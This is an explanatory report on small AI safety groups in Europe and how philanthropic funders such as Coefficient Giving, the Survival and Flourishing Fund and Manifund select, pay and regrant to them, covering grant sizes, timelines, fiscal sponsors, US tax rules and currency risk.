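# Small AI safety organisations in Europe and how philanthropic grants shape their early years

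## Which groups are these, and who pays for them?

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and public advocacy that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from systems far more capable than today's. Technical researchers work on the alignment problem (how to design AI systems that follow their users' intentions) and on tests that reveal a model's dangerous abilities before its release. Others in the field advise governments, train newcomers and campaign. Many of these people work at large institutions, such as Google DeepMind in London and the British government's AI Security Institute. Europe (here including the United Kingdom and Switzerland) also has scattered independent groups with between one and about a dozen staff. Few of them sell anything, and most live on grants from a handful of philanthropic funders, the largest of which is American.

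### The groups

The small groups fall roughly into four kinds. Research groups study AI systems or the theory behind them. Training groups run courses, bootcamps and shared offices for people who want to enter the field. Policy groups write for governments and standards bodies, and campaigning groups try to change public opinion and, through it, the law. Most of the staff figures below come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a worldwide survey from September 2025. These figures are full-time equivalents, so two half-time people count as one.

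| Kind | Group | City | Staff | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) | Prague | 5 | group within Charles University |
| Research | Geodesic Research | Cambridge | 4 | nonprofit |
| Training | London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) | London | 10, with related programmes | nonprofit |
| Training | AI Safety Bulgaria | Sofia | volunteers | volunteer group |
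| Policy | Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | Geneva | 10 | nonprofit |
| Policy | SaferAI | Paris | 14 | nonprofit |
| Policy and training | Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) | Paris | 8 employees, 3 freelancers (at launch) | nonprofit |
| Campaigning | ControlAI | London | 10 | nonprofit |
| Campaigning | PauseAI | Utrecht | 20 | Dutch foundation |

By then, SaferAI, PauseAI and Apollo Research already had more than a dozen staff each. Apollo, which is based in London and tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, grew from no staff in 2023 to 19 two years later.

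These numbers are rough. The survey's compiler used an AI search tool to find organisations, visited their websites, and guessed what fraction of the staff at the larger policy institutes worked on AI safety. In the comments, two readers objected to the figures for the institutions where they worked, one saying that his was far too low and the other that his was too high. The survey lists 5 staff for CeSIA, which reported 8 employees and 3 freelancers when it announced its launch. In a group that small, a difference of three employees is more than a third of the payroll.

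CeSIA also shows how badly the four labels fit a young group. It started in March 2024. By its launch announcement some months later, it was teaching accredited courses at two of France's leading universities and had published a benchmark for the filters meant to catch chatbot misuse. It was also advising the French government on a national evaluation body, helping to draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and coaching YouTubers, one of whose videos drew more than three million views. Its founders conceded that this was a lot of different activities and that they might have to narrow down. CeSIA had grown out of EffiSciences, an association started by students at the four French *écoles normales supérieures*, and its own ten-day bootcamp, ML4Good, was about to become a separate organisation.

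CeSIA's funding was just as mixed. Its eleven people drew on at least seven sources, each with its own forms and timetable. CeSIA named five main backers: the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden, a new Swedish foundation, Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The European Commission's Erasmus+ programme paid for some of the bootcamps. Ryan Kidd provided most of the money for a textbook from a budget he had to give away through the website Manifund.

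Outside London, the groups are thinly spread. *Scaling AI Safety in Europe*, an essay by an organiser in Zürich, describes a field with two main hubs, Berkeley and London, and little to connect people elsewhere, a problem Britain has made worse by making it harder for other Europeans to work there. Volunteers run most of the local groups. AI Safety Bulgaria began in 2024 with a few people organising online courses for the whole country before establishing meetings in Sofia. The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) covers the continent but describes itself as a decentralised effort. The Zürich essay attributes its modest size to limited funding and the weakness of the national organisations it would have to connect. The essayist was planning to build a larger network and so had some reason to emphasise the gap, but the essay's description is consistent with the list above, where London is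 the only city outside France with more than one entry.

Nobody seems to have counted the groups by country. The 2025 survey gives worldwide totals of 67 active technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones, with about 1,100 people between them, up from about 400 in 2022. The closest thing to a national breakdown is a count of papers. According to ETO's *AI safety*, a set of publication statistics from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, authors at German institutions contributed to 5 per cent of the world's AI safety articles between 2019 and 2024, compared with 4 per cent for the United Kingdom, 2 per cent for France, 21 per cent for the United States and 12 per cent for China. Germany has slightly more articles than Britain (2,588 to 2,471) although Britain has the hub, which suggests that the count reflects the size of a country's universities and is a poor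 guide to where the small groups are.

### The vocabulary of grants

A group's **runway** is the number of months it can keep operating on the money it holds. A team with €90,000 in the bank and costs of €15,000 a month has a runway of six months. **General support**, or unrestricted funding, is a grant that a group may spend on anything within its mission. In 2025, BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began in London and now has its headquarters in San Francisco, received $25.6 million in general support for three years from what is now Coefficient Giving. A **project grant**, or restricted funding, pays only for a named piece of work, so a group can hold a good deal of project money and still be unable to pay its rent. The Erasmus+ money, for example, paid for bootcamps but not for CeSIA's policy staff.

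**Field-building** is work that brings people into AI safety, such as the ML4Good bootcamps, as distinct from research itself. A **fiscal sponsor** is a registered charity that receives and administers money for a group with no charitable status of its own, usually for a percentage fee. If the sponsor keeps 7 per cent, the group receives $46,500 of a $50,000 grant. For a handful of volunteers in a country where registration takes months, a fiscal sponsor may be the only way to accept a foreign foundation's money.

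### The funders

The best overview of who gives what is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund's staff update as new figures appear. The numbers in the table come from the 1 November 2026 edition. In the table, "staff" means people who work on AI safety grants, plus a share of the support staff at the larger funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
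|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1B | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250M | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | not listed | $200M | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | not listed | $100M | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | not listed | $100M | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 88 | $64M | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | $45M | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | not listed | $40M | 1 |
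| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $20M | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | 0 | $11M | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not listed | not listed | about $10M | 2 |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 | $8M | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund (until August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | 20 | $4M | 1 |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It finds most of its grantees through its own research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs rounds in which invited evaluators recommend how to divide the money. Until 2026, that money came from Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Lightcone Commons, new in 2026, runs similar rounds for several donors. Manifund lets anyone post a proposal in public, and gives some individuals budgets to grant at their own discretion.

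Four of the others turn up again and again in the accounts of small European groups. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill started in 2018, advises rich donors and moves most of its money by recommending grants to them. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures, that makes grants of $100,000 to $15 million and leaves most unsolicited proposals unanswered. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) is in practice one man, the former BlackRock portfolio manager JueYan Zhang, who has made more than 150 grants since September 2023 with other people's pooled money and specialises in gaps that need filling fast. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which the Centre for Effective Altruism set up in 2017, made small grants to individuals and new projects until it closed in August 2026. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how a given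 sum can do the most good, and much of the early money and staff in AI safety came out of it.)

The size of grant a three-person group can hope for varies widely by funder. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post last updated in January 2025, puts the median AI safety grant at $257,000 for Open Philanthropy, $100,000 for SFF and $25,000 for the LTFF. Open Philanthropy's median would pay a small team for about a year, while the LTFF's would pay one person for a few months. Averages are higher because a few very large grants pull them up. Coefficient's 232 grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, and Manifund's 144 funded projects averaged about $41,000.

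### How concentrated the money is

The 2025 column adds up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient's $409 million is 72 per cent. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) had slightly different figures, roughly $400 million out of $554 million, but the same share. That share is also fairly robust. Astralis, a foundation with British and Swedish arms, has no entry for 2025, but it deployed a little over $30 million in its first eighteen months. Even adding $30 million to the 2025 total would reduce Coefficient's share only to 69 per cent. Manifund's figure for Coefficient combines two of its funds, one for AI and a smaller one, worth $85 million, for global catastrophic risks more generally. Without the second, the share is 67 per cent.

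Funding for 2026 is expected to total about $1.85 billion, with Coefficient's share falling to 54 per cent. The lower share suggests that organisations will have many more funders to approach, but part of the drop depends on an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. By 1 November, the foundation had still not published a list of the AI grants it described in June as nearly final. Without that $250 million, Coefficient's share is 62 per cent. Coefficient's $1 billion also covers catastrophic risks of every kind, so some of it will go to biosecurity.

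Funders listed in separate rows can share a donor. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor to SFF's main round and supplied $29 million of the $63 million recommended. He was also listed as providing about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons. BlueDot, which began making grants on a large scale in 2026, had itself received general support from Coefficient. A European group with grants from Coefficient, SFF and BlueDot might therefore list three funders in its annual report but depend on Moskovitz and his wife for much of the money.

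An applicant with no contacts can send a general application to six of the thirteen funders: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, the GTR fund, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Those six account for about $42 million of the 2025 total, or 7 per cent, and for about 8 per cent of what Manifund expects in 2026. Coefficient also keeps open calls for training programmes, events and other field-building, which considerably improves access for groups that do this work. Most of the rest of the money goes to people the funder has sought out.

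These percentages are rough, because the rows overlap and many entries are guesses. For example, AISTOF made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, whose total for the year was $5.9 million, so the same dollars can appear twice. The figure for AISTOF is mostly a lump estimate, supported by few individual grants. Longview (2025) put its own giving for 2025 at over $50 million for more than 50 projects, Manifund lists $60 million, and a later Longview job advertisement gave $75 million for all its causes together. The forecast for Longview in 2026 changed even more. In July the compiler doubled the rise that Longview's website had shown over half a year and arrived at about $350 million. By November the entry was down to $200 million, based on a hiring page that Longview had since removed. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced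 $20 million a year for AI safety, but as far as Manifund can tell, the money never arrived.

The totals are also worldwide, and Europe's share of them is unknown. The most likely source for it is Trace, a database that Manifund opened in August 2026 and that by November covered $3.5 billion in more than 4,900 grants. But *Announcing Trace* describes searches by organisation, funder and cause, not by country. An estimate would have to start from the recipients' addresses, and it would still be hard to place groups that receive their money through an American fiscal sponsor. At least two of the newer funders have European roots and interests. Astralis names AI safety and governance in Europe as one of its priorities. The GTR fund in Berlin, with €50 million from the investor Jan Beckers to spend over three to seven years, has no geographic focus, but its foundation's earlier grantees include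 Apollo Research and Safe AI Germany.

### From the first grants to the expansion of 2026

Early estimates collected in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* put funding for the whole field at about $9 million in 2017, and funding from effective altruist donors alone at about $40 million in 2019, much of it from Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 the Future Fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX became a second large source. The same post estimates that the fund had given AI safety projects about $32 million by August. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a history built on a dataset of dated events, traces $18.7 million of that to named recipients. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, which ended the fund. Grantees did not receive money they had planned on, and many who had received grants after 11 August had to return them in the bankruptcy proceedings. For a group with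 three months' runway, having to repay was worse, because it had no reserve to cover a grant already spent on salaries. It is unknown how much of these losses fell on European groups, because neither the total nor the repayments are broken down by country, and the best-documented large grants went to American recipients.

The shortage that followed, from 2023 to 2025, hit small grants much harder than large ones. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023 and, according to Coefficient's records, around $409 million in 2025. The second figure uses a wider definition, but that alone does not explain a ninefold rise. The LTFF's managers, by contrast, estimated in September 2023 that it was short about $450,000 a month for the next six months. It still made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, but only 20 in 2025. New groups kept appearing during this period. *A Genealogy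 of AI Safety* records 24 organisations founded worldwide in 2024, more than in any other year, though it covers recent years more thoroughly than earlier ones. More small groups were therefore competing for less start-up funding. Total funding jumped in 2026 and will be more than three times the 2025 total if forecasts hold. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted in July that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the increase came from funders who had been in the field for years. The LTFF had no part in this growth. EA Funds, which ran it, closed it in August, partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work, according to the outgoing managers. EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $0.9 million and one full-time member of staff.

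## How does Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, choose and pay small European groups?

Most Coefficient Giving grants begin with a staff member looking for someone to fund. When it was called Open Philanthropy, the funder said on its website that it almost never funded unsolicited proposals, had no formal process for them and might not reply. It made exceptions for open calls on particular subjects, and it still runs several such calls. A European organiser who has never met a grantmaker will usually have to apply through one of them.

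### From first conversation to decision

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* divides a grant into five stages, and one employee, the grant investigator, follows it through most of them. At the first stage, Strong Interest, the investigator talks to the group and writes a short note for senior colleagues, so that nobody spends weeks on a proposal they would have turned down at once. If they like the idea, the investigator begins the investigation, asking what the group wants to do, why it would matter, what could go wrong and how the group would use grants of different sizes. A typical investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex and multi-year grants usually take four to six months.

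The investigator then writes a fuller case, and senior staff and leadership usually decide on it within a week or two. Coefficient calls a yes "conditional approval" because the organisation that will pay the grant still has to make its legal checks. More than 99.5 per cent of grants with conditional approval were paid, and most of the rest were cancelled or delayed at the grantee's request. A group can therefore plan on the money at this stage, but cannot yet spend it.

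Staff may take a proposal from an open call straight to conditional approval, and a renewal that is not much larger than the last grant can skip the first stage. Some senior programme staff also hold small pools of money for discretionary grants outside the standard approval process. These are probably the quickest grants a small group can get from Coefficient, but the group has to know one of those staff members or come to their attention.

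How long a grant takes also depends on who is seeking it. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* described an initial grant of $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that would draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and Coefficient wanted the institute to exist. A three-person group without a founder of that standing or a project Coefficient wants to see built can expect the usual timetable.

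After payment, the investigator typically checks in about every six months, by phone or with a form, to ask about progress and problems. Small grants may have no check-ins. As its end date approaches, a grant eligible for renewal goes through a new investigation, which focuses on what the group has done since the last one and is sometimes faster. Coefficient's account of the process doesn't include a tapering or closing grant, so a group that is not renewed has only its reserves.

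Investigation takes one to three months, the decision a week or two, and payment about six weeks, for a total of roughly two and a half to five months. A group with a one-year grant that wants no gap in its income therefore has to start on the renewal by about the seventh month, when it may have little to show for the first grant.

### The AI governance call

The call for work on AI governance, which opened in 2024 and closed on 25 January 2026, shows most clearly how an outsider applied. According to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, anyone in any country could send an expression of interest, a form meant to take no more than an hour. The funder aimed to reply to most applicants within one week and to all of them within three. Those who passed then filled in a full proposal, which took two to six hours, and waited up to three more weeks to hear whether an investigation would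 begin. Most of those rejected at the first stage received no feedback.

At that first step, staff looked mainly for a plausible account of how the work would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe (grantmakers call this a theory of change), a record of similar work done well, and signs of good judgement under uncertainty. The budget, the ways the project might backfire and the size of the grant mattered more later.

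Combined with the general timetable, these steps imply a wait of roughly three to six and a half months from submitting the first form to receiving the money. A group with six months of funding left when it applied could have run out before the grant arrived, even if its application was going well.

For a first grant, Coefficient Giving usually preferred to give between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years. It would then consider a renewal, possibly a larger one, and might add money before the first grant ended if the project succeeded early. Coefficient thought projects costing less than $200,000 a year should ideally go to other funders. They could still apply to Coefficient if those funders had rejected them, so a small group had to finish one round of applications before starting the next.

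Other terms favoured groups that already had some standing. Coefficient set a higher bar for general support than for project grants, and expected applicants for general support to be continuing work that had already succeeded. It generally preferred researchers who worked with an established institution. It would fund a well-defined project inside a new organisation, but discouraged applicants from founding an organisation with several broad aims. CeSIA launched with many lines of work, which made it close to the kind of new organisation that Coefficient discouraged.

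The call also attracted more applicants than the staff could handle, so in October 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that it would keep the call open but reject some proposals it would previously have taken further. Fifteen months later Coefficient closed the call so that its staff could spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves. It thinks it will probably open other governance calls but has not decided when.

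Applicants to the call could let Coefficient share their proposal with more than 20 other philanthropists who had asked to hear about such work, so a small new group could use one application to reach donors it had no other way to approach.

### Which calls are open now

The table is current as of 1 November 2026 and combines the funder's own terms with Manifund's latest funder bulletin.

| Call | Pays for | Grant size | Time to decision | Status |
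|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance | policy research, training, general support | usually $200,000 to $2M a year at first, for 1–2 years | up to 3 weeks for each form, then an investigation | closed 25 January 2026 |
| Capacity-building for transformative AI | courses, bootcamps, events, local groups, media, shared offices | from small grants to individuals up to multi-year grants to organisations | most within 3 months | open, no deadline |
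| Programmes and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism and related topics | programmes and events | no published range | within 3 months | open, no deadline |
| Project Tailwind | founders of new AI safety organisations | $200,000 to more than $200M | no published target | open, no deadline |
| Career development and transition | individuals changing careers | set by BlueDot Impact | set by BlueDot Impact | moved to BlueDot on 4 September 2026 |

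Coefficient Giving's approach benefits training groups most. Its call *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* covers nearly everything that this report calls field-building, including part-time projects and regular meetups. Its examples of past grantees include ML4Good, which runs bootcamps, and BlueDot, which runs courses. Student groups apply through a separate form. *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism* covers events on broader subjects. The team behind both calls also accepts general applications from people whose work suits its aims but fits neither call.

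Research and policy groups have fewer ways to apply for funding. The capacity-building team does not mainly fund research itself, though it admits that the line is fuzzy and encourages people in doubt to apply. Open Philanthropy ran a large call for technical safety research in early 2025, but Manifund's list of open calls now includes nothing similar and no longer includes the governance call. A four-person research group in Cambridge or a policy group in Geneva must either persuade staff to approach it or describe part of its work as training.

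The other option is *Project Tailwind*, which Coefficient Giving launched in September 2026 to find founders of "ambitious AI safety initiatives". It offers $200,000 to $2 million at the earliest stage, $2 million to $20 million at the next, and $20 million to more than $200 million for organisations ready to grow. Coefficient automatically rejects submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or appear to be AI-generated. Even the smallest grant is larger than the annual budget of many volunteer groups. The programme may suit two researchers about to leave a big laboratory better than an association that needs €60,000 for its first salaried organiser.

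### Why small requests get lost

With Coefficient's public grants of 2025 averaging about $1.8 million, a group that asks for $100,000 wants about one-eighteenth of the average.

A grant of that size takes more than one-eighteenth of the work, because the investigator still has to meet the founders, understand the plan, write the case and take it to senior staff. If the group is new, the investigator also has no earlier file to start from. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes grantmakers' time as scarce and the creation of new grantees as "far more labor intensive per dollar moved at the beginning". The chief executive, Alexander Berger, thinks this work can lead to larger and better organisations later. That is a much stronger reason to spend months on a founder who might one day use $20 million than on a local group that expects to stay small.

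Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused grantmaking teams. The $409 million granted in 2025 works out to roughly $9.5 million per person, or between five and six grants each at the average grant size. If every grant had been $250,000, each person would have had to complete 38. The workload in 2025 was probably even heavier, because the staff count is from 2026 and Coefficient has been hiring. A sensible grantmaker with this workload looks at large requests first, so small ones wait or go to another funder.

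However, the mean exaggerates the problem because a few very large grants raise it and the public lists are incomplete. According to Berger's letter, the technical safety team gave $157 million in 2025 through more than 200 grants, an average of less than $800,000 each. The public list for Coefficient's main AI fund shows only 189 grants for the whole year, fewer than that one team reports. If the missing grants are mostly small, which seems likely, the typical AI grant is well below $1.8 million.

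Coefficient also makes small grants. Among 24 consecutive grants that Open Philanthropy's database listed in November 2025, for causes from hen cages to zoning laws, the median was $500,000 and seven were below $250,000. One of the seven gave AI Safety Argentina $77,000 for research scholarships, so small foreign groups can get funding. That grant came from the team that builds capacity for work on catastrophic risks, which also runs the open calls for training and events. A small group's chances seem to depend on whether someone at Coefficient has the job of reading small applications, and no team there has had an open call for policy work since January.

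Coefficient has partly solved the problem by passing it on to BlueDot, which it largely funds. BlueDot now offers Seed Grants of $20,000 to $200,000 over 6 to 12 months for new projects and organisations. The application form takes about 45 minutes to complete, and BlueDot decides in about four weeks. It also introduces grantees to larger funders, including Coefficient. A new European group that wants Coefficient's support may therefore do better to start with BlueDot, spend the money well and apply to Coefficient a year later with a track record.

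### What European groups have received

Three grants from 2025 show what the funder buys in Europe when it does buy.

| Group | Amount | Stated purpose | Type | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact (then in London) | $25.6M | general support | general support | 3 years |
| London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) | $1,647,005 | general support | general support | not published |
| Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), London | £845,790 (about $1,037,061) | technical training programme | project grant | not published |

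ARENA teaches programmers the machine-learning engineering they need for technical safety work. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* reproduces the funder's description of its grant. This is formally a project grant, but ARENA does little apart from the programme it funds, so the restriction limits ARENA less than it would limit CeSIA or another group with several lines of work. The grant followed earlier support in July 2024, so ARENA went through two funding decisions in about six months.

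The LISA and ARENA grants came from the capacity-building team, which also lists BlueDot's courses among the examples of what it funds. All three recipients train people or give them somewhere to work, and all three developed in London, where a visiting grantmaker can meet several groups in a day. None of the grants is small. LISA's comes to about $165,000 for each of the ten or so people who work there and in its related programmes. Three grants are too few to describe a whole portfolio, but they are consistent with the funding calls. Coefficient funds European training groups of a certain size fairly readily, but there is much less evidence of it funding new policy and research groups on the continent.

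Whether a grant of this size gives an organisation security depends on how many years it covers. BlueDot could hire in 2025 knowing that the money would last until 2028. If LISA's $1.6 million covers one year, LISA has to apply again almost at once, whereas two years would leave it with half as much per year but far more time to plan.

### How the money crosses the Atlantic

Coefficient Giving LLC, which employs most of the staff, generally pays no grants itself. It sends a formal recommendation to its own grantmaking arm, Coefficient Giving Advisors, Inc., or to an outside partner such as the Good Ventures Foundation, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the National Philanthropic Trust. The partner does the legal checks and transfers the money. A group in Paris may therefore deal with one organisation for months and then sign an agreement with another.

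Which partner pays depends on the recipient. Good Ventures is a private foundation, which under American law is a charity funded mainly by one source, usually a family or a company. The other two outside partners are public charities, which draw on many donors. They run donor-advised funds, accounts whose donors recommend grants for the charity to make. Coefficient can use this network to support companies, individuals and projects that involve lobbying. A private foundation may not earmark money for lobbying.

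American tax law puts extra conditions on grants to foreign groups because Congress feared that foundations would use them to escape domestic rules. Under section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code, a private foundation owes a tax of 20 per cent on a grant to an organisation without the standing of an American public charity, unless the foundation closely supervises the money. Section 4966 sets a similar rule for donor-advised funds, and funders can comply with these rules in two ways.

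Close supervision is called *expenditure responsibility*. Before paying, the foundation looks into the group's record and management. The two sides sign an agreement that limits the money to stated charitable purposes and forbids its use in election campaigns. The group keeps the grant in a separate fund and regularly reports how it spends the money. The foundation also reports the grant to the American tax authorities. These duties suit project grants, which have a fixed purpose and budget, better than general support.

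The alternative is an *equivalency determination*. A lawyer or other qualified tax adviser studies the group's founding documents, activities and accounts and gives a written opinion on whether it would count as a public charity if it were American. If it would, the foundation can treat it much like an American charity and doesn't need the special reports. The opinion costs money and takes time, so it makes most sense for large or repeated grants. It can also be hard to obtain, because one common test requires enough of the group's income to come from the wider public. A young organisation that depends on one large donor can fail that test.

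Coefficient's terms reflect these rules. By default, it doesn't ask grantees for formal written reports, but international organisations without American tax-exempt status typically have to send brief ones on their work, their spending or both. It also warns foreign applicants to expect extra checks, and possible delays if their country restricts money from abroad.

The delay is modest. In 2024 the median time from approval to payment was 40 days for nonprofits outside the United States and 22 days for American ones. Half of the foreign nonprofits therefore waited longer than 40 days. The median was 76 days for foreign universities, 50 for American universities and 22 for individuals. The extra 18 days for foreign nonprofits matter little to a group with a year's runway, but a group with one month left could miss payroll because of them.

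### When a group needs a fiscal sponsor

A group that cannot receive such a grant in its own name needs a fiscal sponsor, which often employs the staff as well and answers to the donor for the spending. The grant tables of the Survival and Flourishing Fund are a good place to see this at work, because they have a column for the "receiving charity". The list for the second half of 2023 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) includes these European groups:

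| Group | Work | Receiving charity | Charity's home |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS | research, Prague | Epistea | Czech Republic |
| Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) | research fellowships | Epistea | Czech Republic |
| MATS London | training for researchers | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | United States |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | policy research | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | United States |
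| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | policy, London | Founders Pledge | Britain and United States |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | policy research, Oxford | Effective Ventures Foundation | Britain |

National effective altruism associations also acted as sponsors. The Swedish association, Effektiv Altruism Sverige, was to receive $378,000 for the Fønix project and $126,600 for a rationality research project. Other European groups, including EffiSciences and AI Forensics, a French group, needed no sponsor and are listed as their own receiving charities. The receiving charity was still "to be determined" for PauseAI, ENAIS and many of the smallest recipients, so the table probably shows less sponsorship than there was.

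Whether a sponsor is American or European affects who does the legal work. When a donor pays the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the grant is domestic, so the rules on foreign recipients don't apply, but the sponsor has to control how people in London or Oxford spend the money. A grant to Epistea is still a foreign grant, but one set of checks on Epistea can cover both ACS and PIBBSS, and the staff deal with an office that knows Czech employment law. Foreign universities wait longest for Coefficient's money, which gave ACS another reason to look outside its host, Charles University.

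Sponsors commonly keep between 5 and 10 per cent of the money they handle, though the fund's table doesn't list fees and terms vary with the services provided. PIBBSS was to receive $186,000 in that round, so the sponsor's share would have been $9,300 at 5 per cent or $18,600 at 10 per cent. That is a fair price for payroll, accounts, insurance and a legal identity, since a small group would struggle to hire even a part-time bookkeeper for the same amount. On a grant of $2 million, 10 per cent is $200,000, enough to employ two or three people to do the same work in-house. Groups therefore have good reason to leave their sponsor as they grow.

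Besides charging a fee, a sponsor holds the group's money and usually signs its contracts, so it can refuse a payment or an unusual hire. If the sponsor gets into financial or legal trouble, every project it hosts has to find a new home at once, even if the project's own finances are sound.

### Who carries the currency risk

European groups pay salaries in pounds, euros, francs or crowns, while their largest donors budget in dollars. The terms of a grant determine who loses money when the exchange rate moves. Open Philanthropy set ARENA's grant at £845,790 and gave the dollar figure only as a conversion, so a weaker dollar would have raised the cost to Open Philanthropy without reducing ARENA's budget.

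A European group that receives a grant in dollars bears the exchange-rate risk. Over the first half of 2025, the euro rose from roughly $1.04 to $1.17, which reduced the value of a $200,000 grant from about €192,000 to €171,000. For a group that spends €15,000 a month, the difference is nearly a month and a half of runway. The risk is greatest when the donor pays in instalments, because the group may hire staff before it knows how much the second payment will be worth in euros. The group gains if the dollar rises, but a team with four months of cash cannot safely count on that. It can ask for the grant in its own currency, which ARENA's case shows is possible, or convert the dollars on the day they arrive.

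## How does regranting through Manifund work?

Ryan Kidd's grant to CeSIA for its textbook was a regrant. In **regranting**, a funder or platform gives individuals a budget and lets them choose the grants. These individuals, called **regrantors**, usually have another job. Kidd, for example, runs MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The FTX Future Fund experimented with regranting in 2022. Manifund took it up the next year, partly because the collapse of FTX had made decisions at other funders especially slow, according to Manifund's review of 2023.

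### From the donor to the group

Manifund needs donors who will let regrantors choose which grants to make with their money. In 2023 an anonymous donor offered about $1.5 million for five regrantors, who could each spend up to about $400,000. Manifund added eleven more with about $50,000 each, mostly using a general support grant from SFF. For the 2025 programme, Manifund had raised $2.25 million by the time it announced its first ten regrantors, who each received at least $100,000. Donors can pay into the programme as a whole, add to the budget of a regrantor they trust, or nominate someone new. Manifund also rewards regrantors with larger budgets. According to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, from the first summer, two regrantors got an extra $50,000 each because their early grants had been so good.

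Any group can post a proposal on Manifund for regrantors and the public to read, or a regrantor who has found a promising project can write the proposal on the recipient's behalf. The proposal states the minimum funding the work needs and a higher goal. In 2024 the researcher Gavin Leech asked for $8,000 for a basic update of his survey of AI safety research, or $17,000 for a fuller one. Two regrantors quickly covered the basic version, and other donors then gave more.

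A regrantor who likes a project commits money to it and explains why. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, gave $200,000 in February 2026 to Forethought, an Oxford group that studies how the world might manage the arrival of superintelligent AI. His explanation began "I asked Forethought to apply." Manifund publishes each grant's regrantor, recipient, amount and reasoning, and suggests that anyone who needs confidentiality go to another funder.

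Manifund's staff then check that the grant is legal, benefits the public and fits the charity's mission. They can veto a grant for any reason but expect to defer to the regrantor in most cases. The recipient signs an agreement to spend the money only on charitable purposes and to stay out of election campaigns. According to *Process for selecting grantees*, published under Manifund's legal name, Manifold for Charity, recipients also promise not to try to influence legislation, a clause Manifund drops only in rare cases. A group like ControlAI or PauseAI therefore has to check which of its activities a regrant could pay for.

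Once Manifund approves a grant, the money appears in the recipient's Manifund account, and the recipient withdraws it. When Manifund launched the programme, it expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. By 2025 it claimed that, when necessary, money could reach the recipient's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommended the grant. By comparison, Coefficient Giving takes roughly two and a half to five months from the start of an investigation. Manifund's list of regrants gives only the month of each one, so it doesn't show how often grants are paid within a week.

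### Missed minimums and fees

A commitment on the site is at first only an offer. Manifund has explained the rule for another of its schemes, in which backers buy shares that pay out if a project later wins a prize. In that scheme, offers go through only if their total covers the founder's minimum costs by a set date. Otherwise, backers keep their money and can offer it elsewhere. Ordinary proposals also collect pending offers. The page of Manifund's co-founder Austin Chen, also a regrantor, showed Manifund holding $200 for a project to build up the AI safety community in Portugal.

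The rule means that a group doesn't have to deliver a €30,000 project with €4,000, but also that it can attract several backers and still receive nothing. It therefore makes sense for an organiser who could do something useful with a small sum to set a low minimum and a much higher goal, as Leech did.

Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5 per cent towards its running costs. A donor who wants regrantors to have $100,000 pays $105,000, so the fee does not come out of the grant. In return, Manifund does much of what a fiscal sponsor does, including for individuals and early-stage groups. Companies may also qualify after further checks. A volunteer group with one small grant may therefore not need to find a fiscal sponsor.

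### What the regrants add up to

Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, lists every grant in the 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026. The median of the 146 grant amounts is between about $6,000 and $7,000.

| | Since 2023 | 2025 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $5.1M | about $2.0M |
| Grants | 331 | 146 |
| Projects | 201 | 88 |
| Mean grant | about $15,400 | about $13,600 |
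| Median grant | not published | about $6,500 |

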